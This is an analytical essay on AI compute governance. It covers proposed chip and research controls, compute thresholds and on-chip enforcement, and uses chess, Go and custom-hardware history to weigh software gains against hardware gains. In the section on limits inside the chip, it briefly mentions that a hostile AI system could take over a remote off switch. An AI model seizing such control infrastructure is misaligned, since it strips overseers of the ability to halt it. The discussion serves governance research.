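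The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants much stricter chip controls than Sastry and colleagues discuss, but does not expect them to be enough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the United States and China to prevent AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They believe such AI would plausibly cause human extinction.

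The agreement would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Developers have already exceeded the upper limit. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, because a hidden data centre would be dangerous even if governments tracked every new chip.

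These limits would not stay effective on their own. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A run just below the monitoring threshold would then match today's largest permitted run after

$$n = \frac{\log(10^{24}/10^{22})}{\log 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years.}$$

At the same rate, in two and a half years a single H100 could do what takes 16 today. Regulators would have to keep lowering the thresholds, and "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous". Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

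They therefore want to restrict research into more capable general AI as well. They are concerned about both steady progress and sudden advances. A single invention can bring as much progress as several years of ordinary research. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation by an estimated factor of 7.2. Researchers might also find, possibly with little warning, an approach unlike today's neural networks that needs far less computing power.

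The ban would allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Governments would enforce it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" and acknowledge that governments could abuse the powers involved. But they see no alternative, because AI could still improve through better algorithms if only chips were limited.

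Go programs show how quickly a training run can drop below a threshold, though the comparison is an inference and the agreement would probably exempt a program that only plays Go. The V100 GPU has a peak speed of about 125 trillion operations per second, so ELF OpenGo's 74 GPU-years come to at most $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations and KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years to at most $6 \times 10^{21}$. Under the MIRI limits, ELF's run would almost certainly have needed approval, but KataGo's would not have, even though KataGo is the stronger program. KataGo's 27 or so GPUs had roughly the same combined peak speed as three or four H100s.

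Scher and colleagues think a research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance general AI. But the main designer of KataGo worked at a trading firm, and Yu Nasu developed NNUE for shogi, so a register of people at the leading laboratories would have missed both of them. Sastry and colleagues warn that restrictions on information may also hinder people who obey the law more than people who ignore it. A ban could still slow progress by ending the open publication and shared testing that KataGo and Stockfish relied on.

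Byrnes thinks even less computing power may be enough. He put the chance at 75% that one gaming PC of 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card, could run artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that can do science as well as John von Neumann and at human speed. He takes the brain as an upper limit. Signals cross its synapses up to about $10^{14}$ times per second, and he allows one operation for each, which gives

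$$10^{14} \times 1 = 10^{14} \text{ operations per second.}$$

The card's peak is nearly the same, at $8.3 \times 10^{13}$. Byrnes then divides the requirement by about 100, because a program could use the brain's methods without imitating its cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He admits that he doesn't justify the figure of 100. He writes that if he is right, AGI will be "abundant and ungovernable" without extraordinary measures such as totalitarian surveillance.

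A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* objected that the brain's operations are sparse, with most connections idle at any moment, while GPUs reach their rated speed only on dense blocks of arithmetic. The loss of speed can be large. Google's first TPU, for example, did about 30 times as many operations per second on one network as on another. A similar loss would leave Byrnes's card with two to three times the speed it needed, instead of more than 80 times.

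Yudkowsky goes further. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, he said he would not be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually fit AGI onto "a home computer from 1995", but he did not know whether getting close would take a hundred years or a thousand. His claim is therefore about the limits of what algorithms can achieve, and gives a regulator no reason to think chip controls will fail soon.

Byrnes does cite chess, quoting the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who said in 2018 that superhuman chess takes "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain". Byrnes finds this plausible, because a program like AlphaZero needs fewer than 50 million weights, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. The example supports the idea that people overestimate how much computation an intellectual task requires. However, it only concerns running a finished program, and training AlphaZero took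 more than 5,000 TPUs. Christiano also thought that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, though he could not say by how much.

Byrnes's 2023 estimate also concerns running an AGI rather than training one, so governments might still control the hardware used to train the first one. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he guessed that one consumer GPU would be enough for training too. That guess depends on a learning algorithm that nobody has published yet, and he acknowledges that most AI safety researchers consider his scenario very unlikely or already refuted.

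### Limits inside the chip

Export controls and registers govern who holds a chip, but the same chip can train a medical program or a dangerous one. Sastry and colleagues note that because governments cannot reliably monitor what foreign buyers do, governments deny chips to whole countries and companies, including many harmless users. A chip with built-in limits on its use could be sold to more buyers. It would also stop a forbidden training run before it finished, whereas a fine or prison sentence comes afterwards.

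Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued for this approach in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues then set out a more ambitious version, which they call flexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), each powerful chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor, which would check the chip's work and enforce agreed limits.

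The supervising processor could also prove, without revealing the owner's data, that the chip had kept to the limits. This could make a treaty possible between governments that do not trust each other. Sastry and colleagues suggest a related use, in which several parties would have to approve a very large training run before the chips would start it. They compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorized person.

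Such plans depend on unproven hardware. Sastry and colleagues call enforcement inside the chip "highly speculative", and warn that criminals or a hostile AI system could take over a remote off switch. Existing chips pose another problem. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider retrofits as well as new designs, but Scher and colleagues note that an owner whose location is secret could refuse an update. The agreement they propose would begin with inspectors in the data centres and add on-chip limits as the technology matured.

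Deep Blue's chess-only chip is a weak precedent for limiting AI chips. Its limit needed no enforcement because the chip lacked the circuits for other tasks, whereas an AI chip has to multiply matrices for every customer, whatever the customer is building. AlphaGo is a less encouraging comparison, since a lock on Google's TPUs would not have kept superhuman Go programs scarce once they could run on a graphics card. By analogy, limits built into AI chips will work only while dangerous systems still need those chips.

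### Resilience and rules for use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) against relying on scarcity at all. They contend that governments cannot dependably stop capable AI from spreading and should instead make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse. For example, filtering out fraudulent email as it arrives is more practical than trying to stop AI systems from writing it.

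Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, criticizes rules that apply above a fixed amount of training computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her 2024 paper, in which she calls the relationship between computation and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several ways to gain capability without crossing a threshold. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or adapt an existing model with further training that typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. They can also let a finished model do more work on each question, for example by producing many answers and choosing the best.

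The last method is a particular problem for rules about training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that a model below the threshold could, with enough computation at the time of use, become as capable as one above it. A revised threshold would have to account for how each customer runs the model. However, the paper also notes that a model from the GPT-4 generation might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much computation. Running a model on that scale would also require many chips, so this argument weakens the case for training thresholds more than the case for controlling chips.

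Thresholds can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed $10^{25}$ operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, by the end of 2028. Regulators could then have more models than they can examine, many of them far behind the leading models.

Defenders of compute thresholds propose a more limited use for them than Hooker's criticism implies. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe them as an imprecise way to select models for closer study. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call them "one tool among many" and want regulators to combine them with tests of what a model can do. If crossing a threshold only triggers an examination, regulators can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a ban.

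The case for resilience is weaker in biology. Scher and colleagues argue that some attacks are cheap to launch and extremely difficult to defend against, and that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have an advantage for a while. Rules on use have a similar problem. Sastry and colleagues point out that a few chips can run a stolen or published model, often without any regulator knowing, so they expect rules on deployment to be necessary but insufficient. Pilz and colleagues also want both resilience and rules on use, and recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA so that a person with dangerous instructions cannot easily obtain the materials.

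Chess shows that rules for use can work after a capability has spread to everyone. Stockfish is free, and tournament organizers protect their events by forbidding players to consult it and watching for cheats, without needing to control processors. But applying this to AI is also an inference, and it holds only for harm that people can tolerate and correct. Nobody can undo the release of a pathogen the way an organizer can annul a game won by cheating.

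### What each view expects

The researchers disagree on four questions, which concern software, special-purpose chips, ordinary processors and how to tell chips apart. Few of them address the questions in this form, so most of the answers here are inferences from their arguments.

| View | How much does better software matter, compared with faster chips? | When does a special-purpose chip keep its lead? | How soon do capabilities reach ordinary processors? | Can a rule or a circuit separate dangerous chips from ordinary ones? |
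|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are a lasting control point | Both make a given capability cheaper, but the largest users benefit too | While more computation still brings valuable new abilities | Late enough for governments to prepare | Yes, while AI chips remain few and distinct |
| Chip control buys time | Software alone could eventually make chip limits useless | Until research finds methods that need far less computation | Gradually at about three times less computation a year, or suddenly after a breakthrough | For now, but not once consumer computers are enough |
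| Build limits into the chips | Better software means the limits must be adjustable | While dangerous systems need chips that carry the limits | Slowly enough to replace or retrofit the existing stock | Yes, by checking what a chip does as well as who owns it |
| Rely on resilience and rules for use | Software changes too fast for a fixed threshold | Too unpredictably for safety to depend on it | Soon enough that defences should assume wide access | Not reliably, because the danger depends on the use |

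## How much was better software, and how much was faster ordinary chips?

If PC programs overtook Deep Blue and Hydra mainly because of better software, slower progress in ordinary chips would only have postponed the result. If the main cause was faster PCs, controls on chip progress might have kept the special-purpose machines ahead.

Ratings over time cannot separate the effect of better software from that of faster chips, because programs and computers improved together. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) describes an example from 2008. The top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) list jumped when the association moved to PCs with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and a new version of the program Rybka took the lead at the same time. Ratings also jumped on two other lists that had not changed their hardware.

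### Swapping programs and computers

Testers can separate the two effects by running an old program on a new computer and a new program on an old one. In one small example, the SSDF tested two versions of Jon Dart's chess program Arasan on two generations of PC. Three of the ratings below come from *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). The fourth, 3,285, follows from figures in *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) if the SSDF used the newer PC for that test, which seems likely.

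| | Older PC | Newer PC | Gain from the newer PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arasan 21.2 | 3,237 | 3,285 | 48 |
| Arasan 23.4 | 3,439 | 3,524 | 85 |
| Gain from the newer program | 202 | 239 | 287 for both changes |

Upgrading both the PC and the program adds 287 points, but hardware's share of the gain depends on which upgrade is counted first. If the PC is counted first, it adds 48 points and the program then adds 239, so hardware gets 17% of the credit. If the program is counted first, it adds 202 points and the PC then adds 85, so hardware gets 30%. Neither order is more correct. The newer program had played only 160 games on the newer PC, which leaves a margin of error of up to about 40 points, so the 37-point difference between the two estimates of the hardware gain could be chance.

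Paul Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) attributes such a difference, when it is real, to a third factor besides better software and faster chips, which is software better adapted to bigger computers. He offered up to $10,000 for a test that would measure all three, and proposed comparing amounts of computation instead of ratings. The tester first finds how little computation the new program needs to match the old one running at its normal speed, which measures plain improvement in software. The tester then finds how much computation the old program needs to match the new one at modern speed, which measures improvement and adaptation together.

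### Old chess programs on new computers

Robert Hyatt, who wrote the programs Crafty and Cray Blitz, ran one of the largest tests. Posting as bob in *Final results* (2010), he put a 1995 version of Crafty and a current one on the same computers and played 60,000 games with each. The new version was 360 points stronger. He then cut the 1995 version to half speed, which made it 76 points weaker, and to a quarter, which weakened it by another 88.

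He estimated that the best PC of 2010 ran Crafty about 1,000 times as fast as a PC of 1995, or about ten doublings in speed. At 80 points per doubling, hardware had added 800 points, more than twice the gain from software. But he had measured only two of the ten doublings, and said he did not particularly trust either total. Another poster objected that Crafty was no longer representative of chess software. It had been competitive with any program in the mid-1990s, but by 2010 it was 200 to 300 points behind Rybka. Adding those points to the software gain lowers hardware's share of the total gain from 69% to between 55% and 59%.

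A later test found a much smaller contribution from hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), posted by hippke on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, ran Rebel 6 on a rented modern server. The SSDF had rated the program at 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. In 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest, which put its rating at 2689, 941 points below Stockfish's 3630. Faster hardware therefore accounted for 274 points, or 23%, of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the old PC and Stockfish on the server.

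The 23% applies only if the hardware changes first, and it combines ratings from two lists whose scales may differ. Measuring the other order would require testing a modern program on the Pentium, and the available estimates of how it would rate differ too much to be useful. hippke assumed that the Pentium examined 90,000 positions per move. hippke's own measurements suggest that the 2016 program Stockfish 8 would rate about 2,870 at that number. But benchmark speeds that hippke collected imply more than a million positions in three minutes, which would put Stockfish 8 at about 3,215. It rated 3,302 at modern speed. Faster hardware could thus account for nearly half of the gain from Rebel 6 to Stockfish 8, or only a tenth.

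hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, avoids most of these problems. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast between those years, and that much extra speed added 189 points to the older version. Stockfish 13 was 379 points ahead on an independent rating list and 631 ahead in the project's own tests, which exaggerate differences because the versions play only each other. hippke divided 189 by each gap and credited hardware with 30% to 50% of the progress.

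Both gaps, however, are between versions running on equal hardware, so the gain from the faster processor must be added to them. Hardware's share should be 189 out of 568 points (33%) for one gap and 189 out of 820 (23%) for the other. Measuring by computation gives a similar answer. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, so software contributed five doublings and hardware three, which makes hardware's share 38%. All the games allowed 30 seconds or less for the whole game, and hippke only assumed that longer ones would give the same result.

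At that rate, better software took about 19 months to halve the computation that Stockfish needed. Scher and colleagues assume much faster progress in training AI systems, with the computation needed falling to a third each year.

### A new chess program on old computers

hippke had begun with the opposite test. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) takes its title from a term for the situation in which computers are already fast enough for some task but nobody has yet written good enough software. hippke limited Stockfish 8 to the number of positions that slower computers could have examined, and set up 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and a series of older programs. The result was that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 on a 100 MHz 486, a desktop PC chip from 1994. IBM needed 480 chess chips to reach that level three years later.

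The date is less certain than the first post suggests. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke replaced general measures of processor speed with Stockfish's own speed on old PCs and moved the date to 1997. But the numbers in this second post fit the original date better. Stockfish 8 needed roughly 80,000 positions per move for a rating of 2850. The rating list hippke used has a pace of 22.5 seconds per move, so reaching that rating requires about 3,600 positions per second. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searched 6,200 per second.

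On either date, a PC from Deep Blue's time could have played at about Deep Blue's level with 2016 software. The comparison with Kasparov is loose, because a rating of 2850 on a list of programs need not equal 2850 among people. hippke also gave the slowed program as much memory as the fast one, which few owners of a 486 would have had, but tests by others suggest that memory makes a difference of only a few points. Programs with large neural networks did worse on slow computers. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 at the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium.

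Hsu's slowed chip was an early sign that a machine with a better evaluation could beat a program of similar speed. hippke's test goes further, because Stockfish 8 had no special circuits to speed up its evaluation.

### Estimates from the historical record

Grace covered a longer period without running new games. She found that chess programs had gained about 50 rating points per year over four decades, and that hardware could explain about half of the gain. She called these estimates very noisy. Some earlier researchers had in effect attributed all of the improvement to hardware. They noted that between 1978 and 1989 each extra ply of search came with a gain of 200 points, the same as in Thompson's experiments with Belle. Grace found this implausible because it would mean that a decade of programming had contributed roughly nothing.

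The result depends mostly on how many rating points a doubling of speed adds. Chess programmers commonly say 60, while Grace's figures for doubling the number of processors range from 30 to 60. If computers double in speed every 18 months, hardware adds 20 to 40 points per year, which is 40% to 80% of her total. A poster in the forum thread *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?* used 60 points and the same 18 months for the period from 2003 to 2016, which gave about 500 points from hardware and 600 from software.

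Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) give hardware far more credit in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. In their data on 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, or 73 per doubling. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength.

That 88% is a correlation, not the share of progress that hardware caused. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, programs gained an average of 37.6 points and used 38% more computing power each year. Software improved over the same decades, so the regression's estimate for computing power includes the effect of any software improvement that arrived alongside it. The calendar year would probably have predicted the ratings almost as well. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers' experiments have already shown more computing power improves performance.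 Hyatt's half-speed runs are one such experiment, but he needed a separate test to measure the software's contribution.

### Why extra speed adds fewer points at the top

In hippke's measurements, extra speed helped much less when the engine was already fast. Stockfish 8 lost 335 points when it was cut from 8,500 positions per move to 4,300, but only 14 when it was cut from 17.5 million to 8.7 million.

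The gain per doubling does fall, but probably not that far. The last figure rests on 100 games, too few to measure a gap of that size. A poster in *Stockfish 8*, a forum thread about the same program, said that doubling the thinking time added about 90 points in games of several minutes. The program Houdini 3 kept gaining about 70 points per doubling until it examined more than four million positions per move.

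The Stockfish project's own data show a milder decline. According to *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), a program that runs 1% faster gains 2.10 points when each side starts with ten seconds, and 1.43 points when each starts with a minute. A doubling is about 70 successive gains of 1%, so if they all had the same value, it would add

$$70 \times 2.10 \approx 147 \quad\text{or}\quad 70 \times 1.43 \approx 100 \text{ points.}$$

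The project recommends its rule only for speed-ups of less than about 5%, and it plays versions of the program against one another, which inflates the numbers. But the ratio between the numbers still shows that the program gained about a third less from extra speed when it had six times as much time.

Part of the decline comes from the rating scale. Strong programs draw most of their games with each other (85% in the test of Stockfish 8), and a side that draws nearly every game cannot build a large rating lead. A poster in *Doubling of time control* extrapolated from matches between copies of the program Komodo and guessed that a doubling would add nothing at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800, where every game would end in a draw. Software gains shrink for the same reason. The Stockfish project reports that version 17.1, from 2025, gained no more than 20 points over its predecessor, although it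 won nearly twice as many pairs of games as it lost.

hippke used diminishing returns to explain why hardware seemed to matter less over longer periods: about half of the gain over 10 years, but only 22% over 25. Much of that contrast disappears once the share for Stockfish 3 and 13 falls to between 23% and 38%.

Enough extra hardware could still keep an older program ahead for a while. One poster in *Hydra vs. Todays Top* recalled that Houdini 3 easily beat Rybka on equal hardware, but that a cluster version of Rybka on 188 processor cores was better than Houdini 3 on 12. The poster expected the 2022 version of Stockfish, running on a single core, to beat the whole cluster. These are memories and guesses, given without match scores.

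### The computation behind better software

A swap test measures only the computation a program uses during a game. Programmers also used a great deal of computation beforehand, and the results of that earlier computation are counted as software in these tests.

Stockfish's testing system is a good example. Confirming a gain of 2 rating points takes about 58,000 games. At 30 seconds per game, that is 20 days of work for one modern processor core, or less than an hour for a thousand volunteers. A core that examines 1.5 million positions per second is about 240 times as fast as the 75 MHz Pentium, so one such PC would have needed

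$$20 \text{ days} \times 240 \approx 13 \text{ years}$$

to run the same test. Programmers in 1995 could have played shorter games or tested fewer ideas, but they could not have found small improvements at the same rate. Stockfish 8 had gone through more than three years of this testing. When hippke slowed it to the speed of a 486, it kept everything its developers had learned on much faster machines.

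Neural networks also make it harder to separate software gains from hardware gains. Stockfish 13 already evaluated positions with an NNUE network, so the 77% that hippke credits to software in the Rebel test includes the results of training that network on modern computers. Christiano wanted to exclude any knowledge that took more computation to produce than the old program's developers had available, or at least to measure its effect. hippke's tests left out opening libraries and endgame tables, but nobody has removed the effect of automated testing.

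New hardware also changes which programs are worth writing. A poster in *The future of computer chess* points out that early chess computers had little memory as well as slow processors, which ruled out some methods. The 2020 NNUE network takes up 21 megabytes of memory, more than many PCs had in the early 1990s.

Swap tests indicate fairly clearly that since about 2013, software has contributed more than faster processors to the playing strength of chess programs, probably between 60% and 80% of the gain. For earlier decades, estimates of the hardware share range from about a quarter to two thirds, and half is a reasonable guess. Better software alone could have brought a mid-1990s PC to Deep Blue's level. But its developers had faster PCs to test it on, so a freeze on PC speeds in 1997 would have delayed them, though nobody knows by how long. A restriction on supercomputers or chess chips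 would hardly have affected them, because they did nearly all their testing on ordinary computers.

### Go before and after neural networks

Before AlphaGo, the evidence for Go looked much like that for chess. Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone per year for three decades, and that hardware could account for around half of this. Programs then judged positions by playing out partly random games. Doubling the number of these games per move at first added about 100 rating points, enough for a program to win roughly 65% of games against itself without the doubling, but later doublings added less. Software also explained some of the difference between programs. In a 2008 experiment, the leading program, MoGo, needed only 64 of these games per move to match the weaker FatMan with 1,024.

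Thompson and colleagues found nearly the same relationship between computing power and strength in Go as in chess, at 246 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. But across 104 results, computing power explained only 49% of the variation in strength. Computing power is also harder to measure in Go because the machines were so different. To compare AlphaGo with Deep Blue, Thompson and colleagues counted each of AlphaGo's CPUs, GPUs and TPUs as 16 processors, although a single TPU has about 65,000 multipliers.

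A trend of this kind can fail badly when methods change. AlphaGo Zero ran on a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee, so by the trend it should have been about 265 points weaker, but it was more than 1,400 points stronger.

Nobody seems to have published a full swap test for Go that covers the arrival of neural networks. A commenter on Christiano's post offers a partial one. KataGo, running on one CPU core with a single trial per move, held a rank of 5 dan, a strong amateur level, on the Online Go Server. The commenter says older programs could not reach that rank even on large computing clusters. If so, no realistic amount of extra hardware would have made up for the older software.

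The commenter nevertheless gave most of the credit to hardware, arguing that the search methods were old and that new chips had made it practical to train large networks. KataGo's training supports part of this argument. It took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one V100 GPU, whose peak speed is nearly 100 times that of the server CPU in Google's TPU tests. At those rates, one such CPU would have needed about 135 years. An organization with several thousand CPUs could have finished in weeks, but only by using Wu's methods, which he developed on GPUs after DeepMind had shown that the approach worked. ELF OpenGo's less efficient training would have taken the same CPUs about 50 times as long.

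For Go, the answer depends on whether one counts playing or training. Because of better software, a program running on one graphics card can probably beat the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol on 48 TPUs, but people needed fast parallel chips to produce that software when they did. Limits on GPUs and TPUs before 2015 would probably have delayed superhuman Go programs. After Facebook and the volunteer projects released their weights, such limits could not have stopped people who already owned a suitable computer from running those programs.

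## When does a special-purpose chip keep its lead?

Deep Blue and Hydra competed with PC processors when those processors were improving unusually fast. Thompson and Spanuth (2018) argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that this rapid progress kept most buyers away from specialized chips until the mid-2000s, and that slower progress since then has made them attractive again. (This is Neil Thompson, who also worked on the study of 31 chess programs, not Ken Thompson of Belle.) If Thompson and Spanuth are right, chess chips may have lost because of when they were built, and AI chips could do better.

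Thompson and Spanuth compare processors with electric motors. In 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. Hamilton-Beach sold a universal motor for $11.50 that could drive several appliances. Powerful motors stayed expensive, so manufacturers eventually gave each appliance its own motor. Computing moved toward general-purpose processors instead, because each generation of them was so much better than the last.

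### What a special chip has to earn back

A special-purpose chip gains most on work that splits into many parallel calculations, arrives in a predictable order, rarely needs data from distant memory and tolerates low precision. The gains vary widely even within one field. Nvidia's own figures, which Thompson and Spanuth reproduce, show that GPUs speed up three molecular simulation programs by 6, 14 and 34 times.

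The cost of designing the chip counts against this gain. Thompson and Spanuth put that cost at about $80 million for a chip on the newest manufacturing process in 2018 and $30 million for one on an older process. A $30 million design adds $30 to the cost of each chip if a million are made. If only 10,000 are made, it adds $3,000 to a chip that costs only about $50 to manufacture.

In their model, a buyer can spend the same money on one special chip or on a series of ordinary chips, each replaced after four years. Suppose the special chip starts out $s$ times as fast, ordinary chips improve by a fraction $g$ each year, and the money would pay for $T$ years of ordinary chips. The special chip does more work over that time if

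$$s > \frac{(1+g)^T-1}{T\ln(1+g)}.$$

The right-hand side is the average speed of the ordinary chips over the whole period, relative to the speed of the first one. A small production run makes the special chip expensive, which lengthens $T$ and gives ordinary chips more time to improve.

Compound growth also gives the date at which ordinary chips draw level. After $t$ years they are $(1+g)^t$ times as fast as at the start, and this equals $s$ when

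$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)}.$$

Thompson and Spanuth take their rates from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which estimated that processors' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 and by 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. The table combines the catch-up times at those rates with the production runs from their model:

| Initial speed advantage | Catch-up time at 48% a year | Catch-up time at 8% a year | Chips needed at 48% | Chips needed at 8% |
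|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 years | 9 years | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 times | 6 years | 30 years | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 times | 12 years | 60 years | 83,000 | 15,000 |

The production runs in the last column are not realistic forecasts, though the direction of the change is more believable. At 15,000 copies, a special chip costs about 20 times as much as an ordinary one, and the same money would buy about 82 years of ordinary chips. In the model, the special chip therefore works for 82 years, which is longer than anyone keeps a chip.

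The 60-year figure also depends on the measure of progress. On SPECint, a standard test of processor speed, Thompson and Spanuth report gains of 52% a year from 1985 to 2005 and 22% after that. At 22%, a hundredfold lead lasts 23 years. *KHARMA* (2024), which describes software for simulating gas around black holes, gives growth rates since 2008 equivalent to about 9% a year for a single processor core but 32% for programs that use many cores. At 32%, the lead lasts less than 17 years. Chess programs can use many cores, so the 8% rate probably understates how fast their hardware has improved.

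### New algorithms and new versions of the chip

The catch-up formula has no term for better algorithms or for a redesign of the special chip. Let $a$ be the yearly gain from new software that only the ordinary machine can use, and $h$ the yearly gain from redesigning the special chip. Then

$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)+\ln(1+a)-\ln(1+h)}.$$

Better software halved the computation that Stockfish needed about every 19 months, a gain of 55% a year. If ordinary chips improve by 8% a year, a hundredfold lead lasts 60 years against the hardware gains alone, but only 9 years if the special chip can use none of the new software methods. If the chip's makers redesign it fast enough to offset both gains, the ordinary machine never catches up.

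Redesigning chips has limits too. In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff argue that specialized chips will also improve more slowly once manufacturers stop fitting more transistors on each chip. Andrews pairs this paper with Thompson and Spanuth's in his lecture slides, *The Decline of GPT’s and Feasibility of Specialization*.

Deep Blue allows a rough test of the formula. It averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches, while the fastest commercial PC program in early 1997 examined 140,000 to 350,000, so Deep Blue was 360 to 900 times faster. Improving at 52% a year, PCs would have needed 14 to 16 years to match its speed, reaching it between 2011 and 2013.

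Deep Fritz beat the world champion in 2006, nine years after Deep Blue did. PC programs had become 23 to 57 times as fast in that time, close to the 43 times expected from nine years of 52% annual growth. Deep Fritz still examined only about 8 million positions per second, a sixteenth of Deep Blue's speed, so better search and evaluation presumably made up the difference. Because the two matches were against different champions, they don't establish that the machines were equally strong, but they give a rough idea of how much the speedup and the better software each contributed.

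If PCs had improved by only 8% a year after 1997, and software had still contributed a factor of 16 every nine years, then by the same arithmetic a PC would have reached that level between 2012 and 2015. Slower processors would have delayed the defeat of chess hardware by six to nine years rather than prevented it. The delay would have been somewhat longer if programmers with slower PCs had also found fewer improvements.

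The chess chip's small market made both problems worse. Even a set-up cost of $1 million, the rough figure from the forum thread on FPGA chess, adds more than $2,000 to each of Deep Blue's 480 chips. The design took over three years, and PCs that improve by 52% a year become 3.5 times as fast in three years. Nobody paid for Hsu's planned successor, so Deep Blue gained nothing from redesign after 1997.

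### Where custom hardware lost, and where it stayed ahead

Lisp machines lost their lead around the same time. In the 1980s, companies such as Symbolics sold workstations built for Lisp, a programming language then popular with AI researchers. A Lisp program does not have to declare whether an item is a number, a list or something else, so the computer has to check while the program runs. Lisp machines stored a tag with every item to identify its type and checked the tag in hardware during the calculation, while ordinary processors needed extra instructions to do the check.

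Saving a few instructions per operation gives a modest advantage. If a Lisp machine was three times as fast as an ordinary workstation, workstations improving by 52% a year would have caught up in two and a half years, less time than Hsu spent designing his chip. Lisp compilers for ordinary processors also improved, and by the early 1990s the market for Lisp machines had collapsed. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) says this was the general pattern of the time, with the next generation of general processors quickly surpassing the gains from special hardware, so chip makers had little reason to experiment.

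In Bitcoin mining, by contrast, special-purpose chips have kept their lead over ordinary processors. A miner takes a block of transactions, adds a trial number and applies a fixed scrambling function, SHA-256, twice. If the result is below a target, the miner can add the block and collect a reward. Otherwise the miner tries another number. The trials are independent and need almost no memory, so a chip can hold many copies of the same small circuit. Miners moved from CPUs to GPUs, then to FPGAs and, from 2013, to ASICs.

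*Arch2030* (2016) estimates that special-purpose circuits (ASICs) can be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient per operation as software on a general-purpose chip. This estimate covers ASICs of all kinds and is not a measurement of mining chips. At that ratio, ordinary processors would need more than 23 years to catch up if their efficiency improved by 48% a year, and about 120 years if it improved by 8%.

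The mining function has also stayed the same since Bitcoin began in 2009, so a better search method never makes a mining chip obsolete. The reward continues to depend on speed because the network makes the target harder to reach as miners add equipment. Chess sponsors could stop funding faster machines once they had beaten the best players, but a miner who stops buying better chips loses income to those who continue, so manufacturers can always sell a new generation.

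Mining has an enormous market, but Anton, a line of supercomputers from D. E. Shaw Research, shows that custom hardware can stay ahead without one. Anton simulates molecules such as proteins. As D. E. Shaw Research's *Core Technologies* explains, such a simulation calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms slightly and repeats. The steps are very short, commonly about 2.5 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), and each depends on the one before. To simulate 100 microseconds in a day, the machine must complete

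$$\frac{100 \times 10^{-6}}{2.5 \times 10^{-15}} = 40 \text{ billion steps,}$$

or more than 460,000 per second. That leaves about two microseconds for each step, including the time the chips need to exchange data. A large cluster of GPUs has more than enough arithmetic for this but loses time to communication, much as Deep Blue's chips lost time while the software divided up the search.

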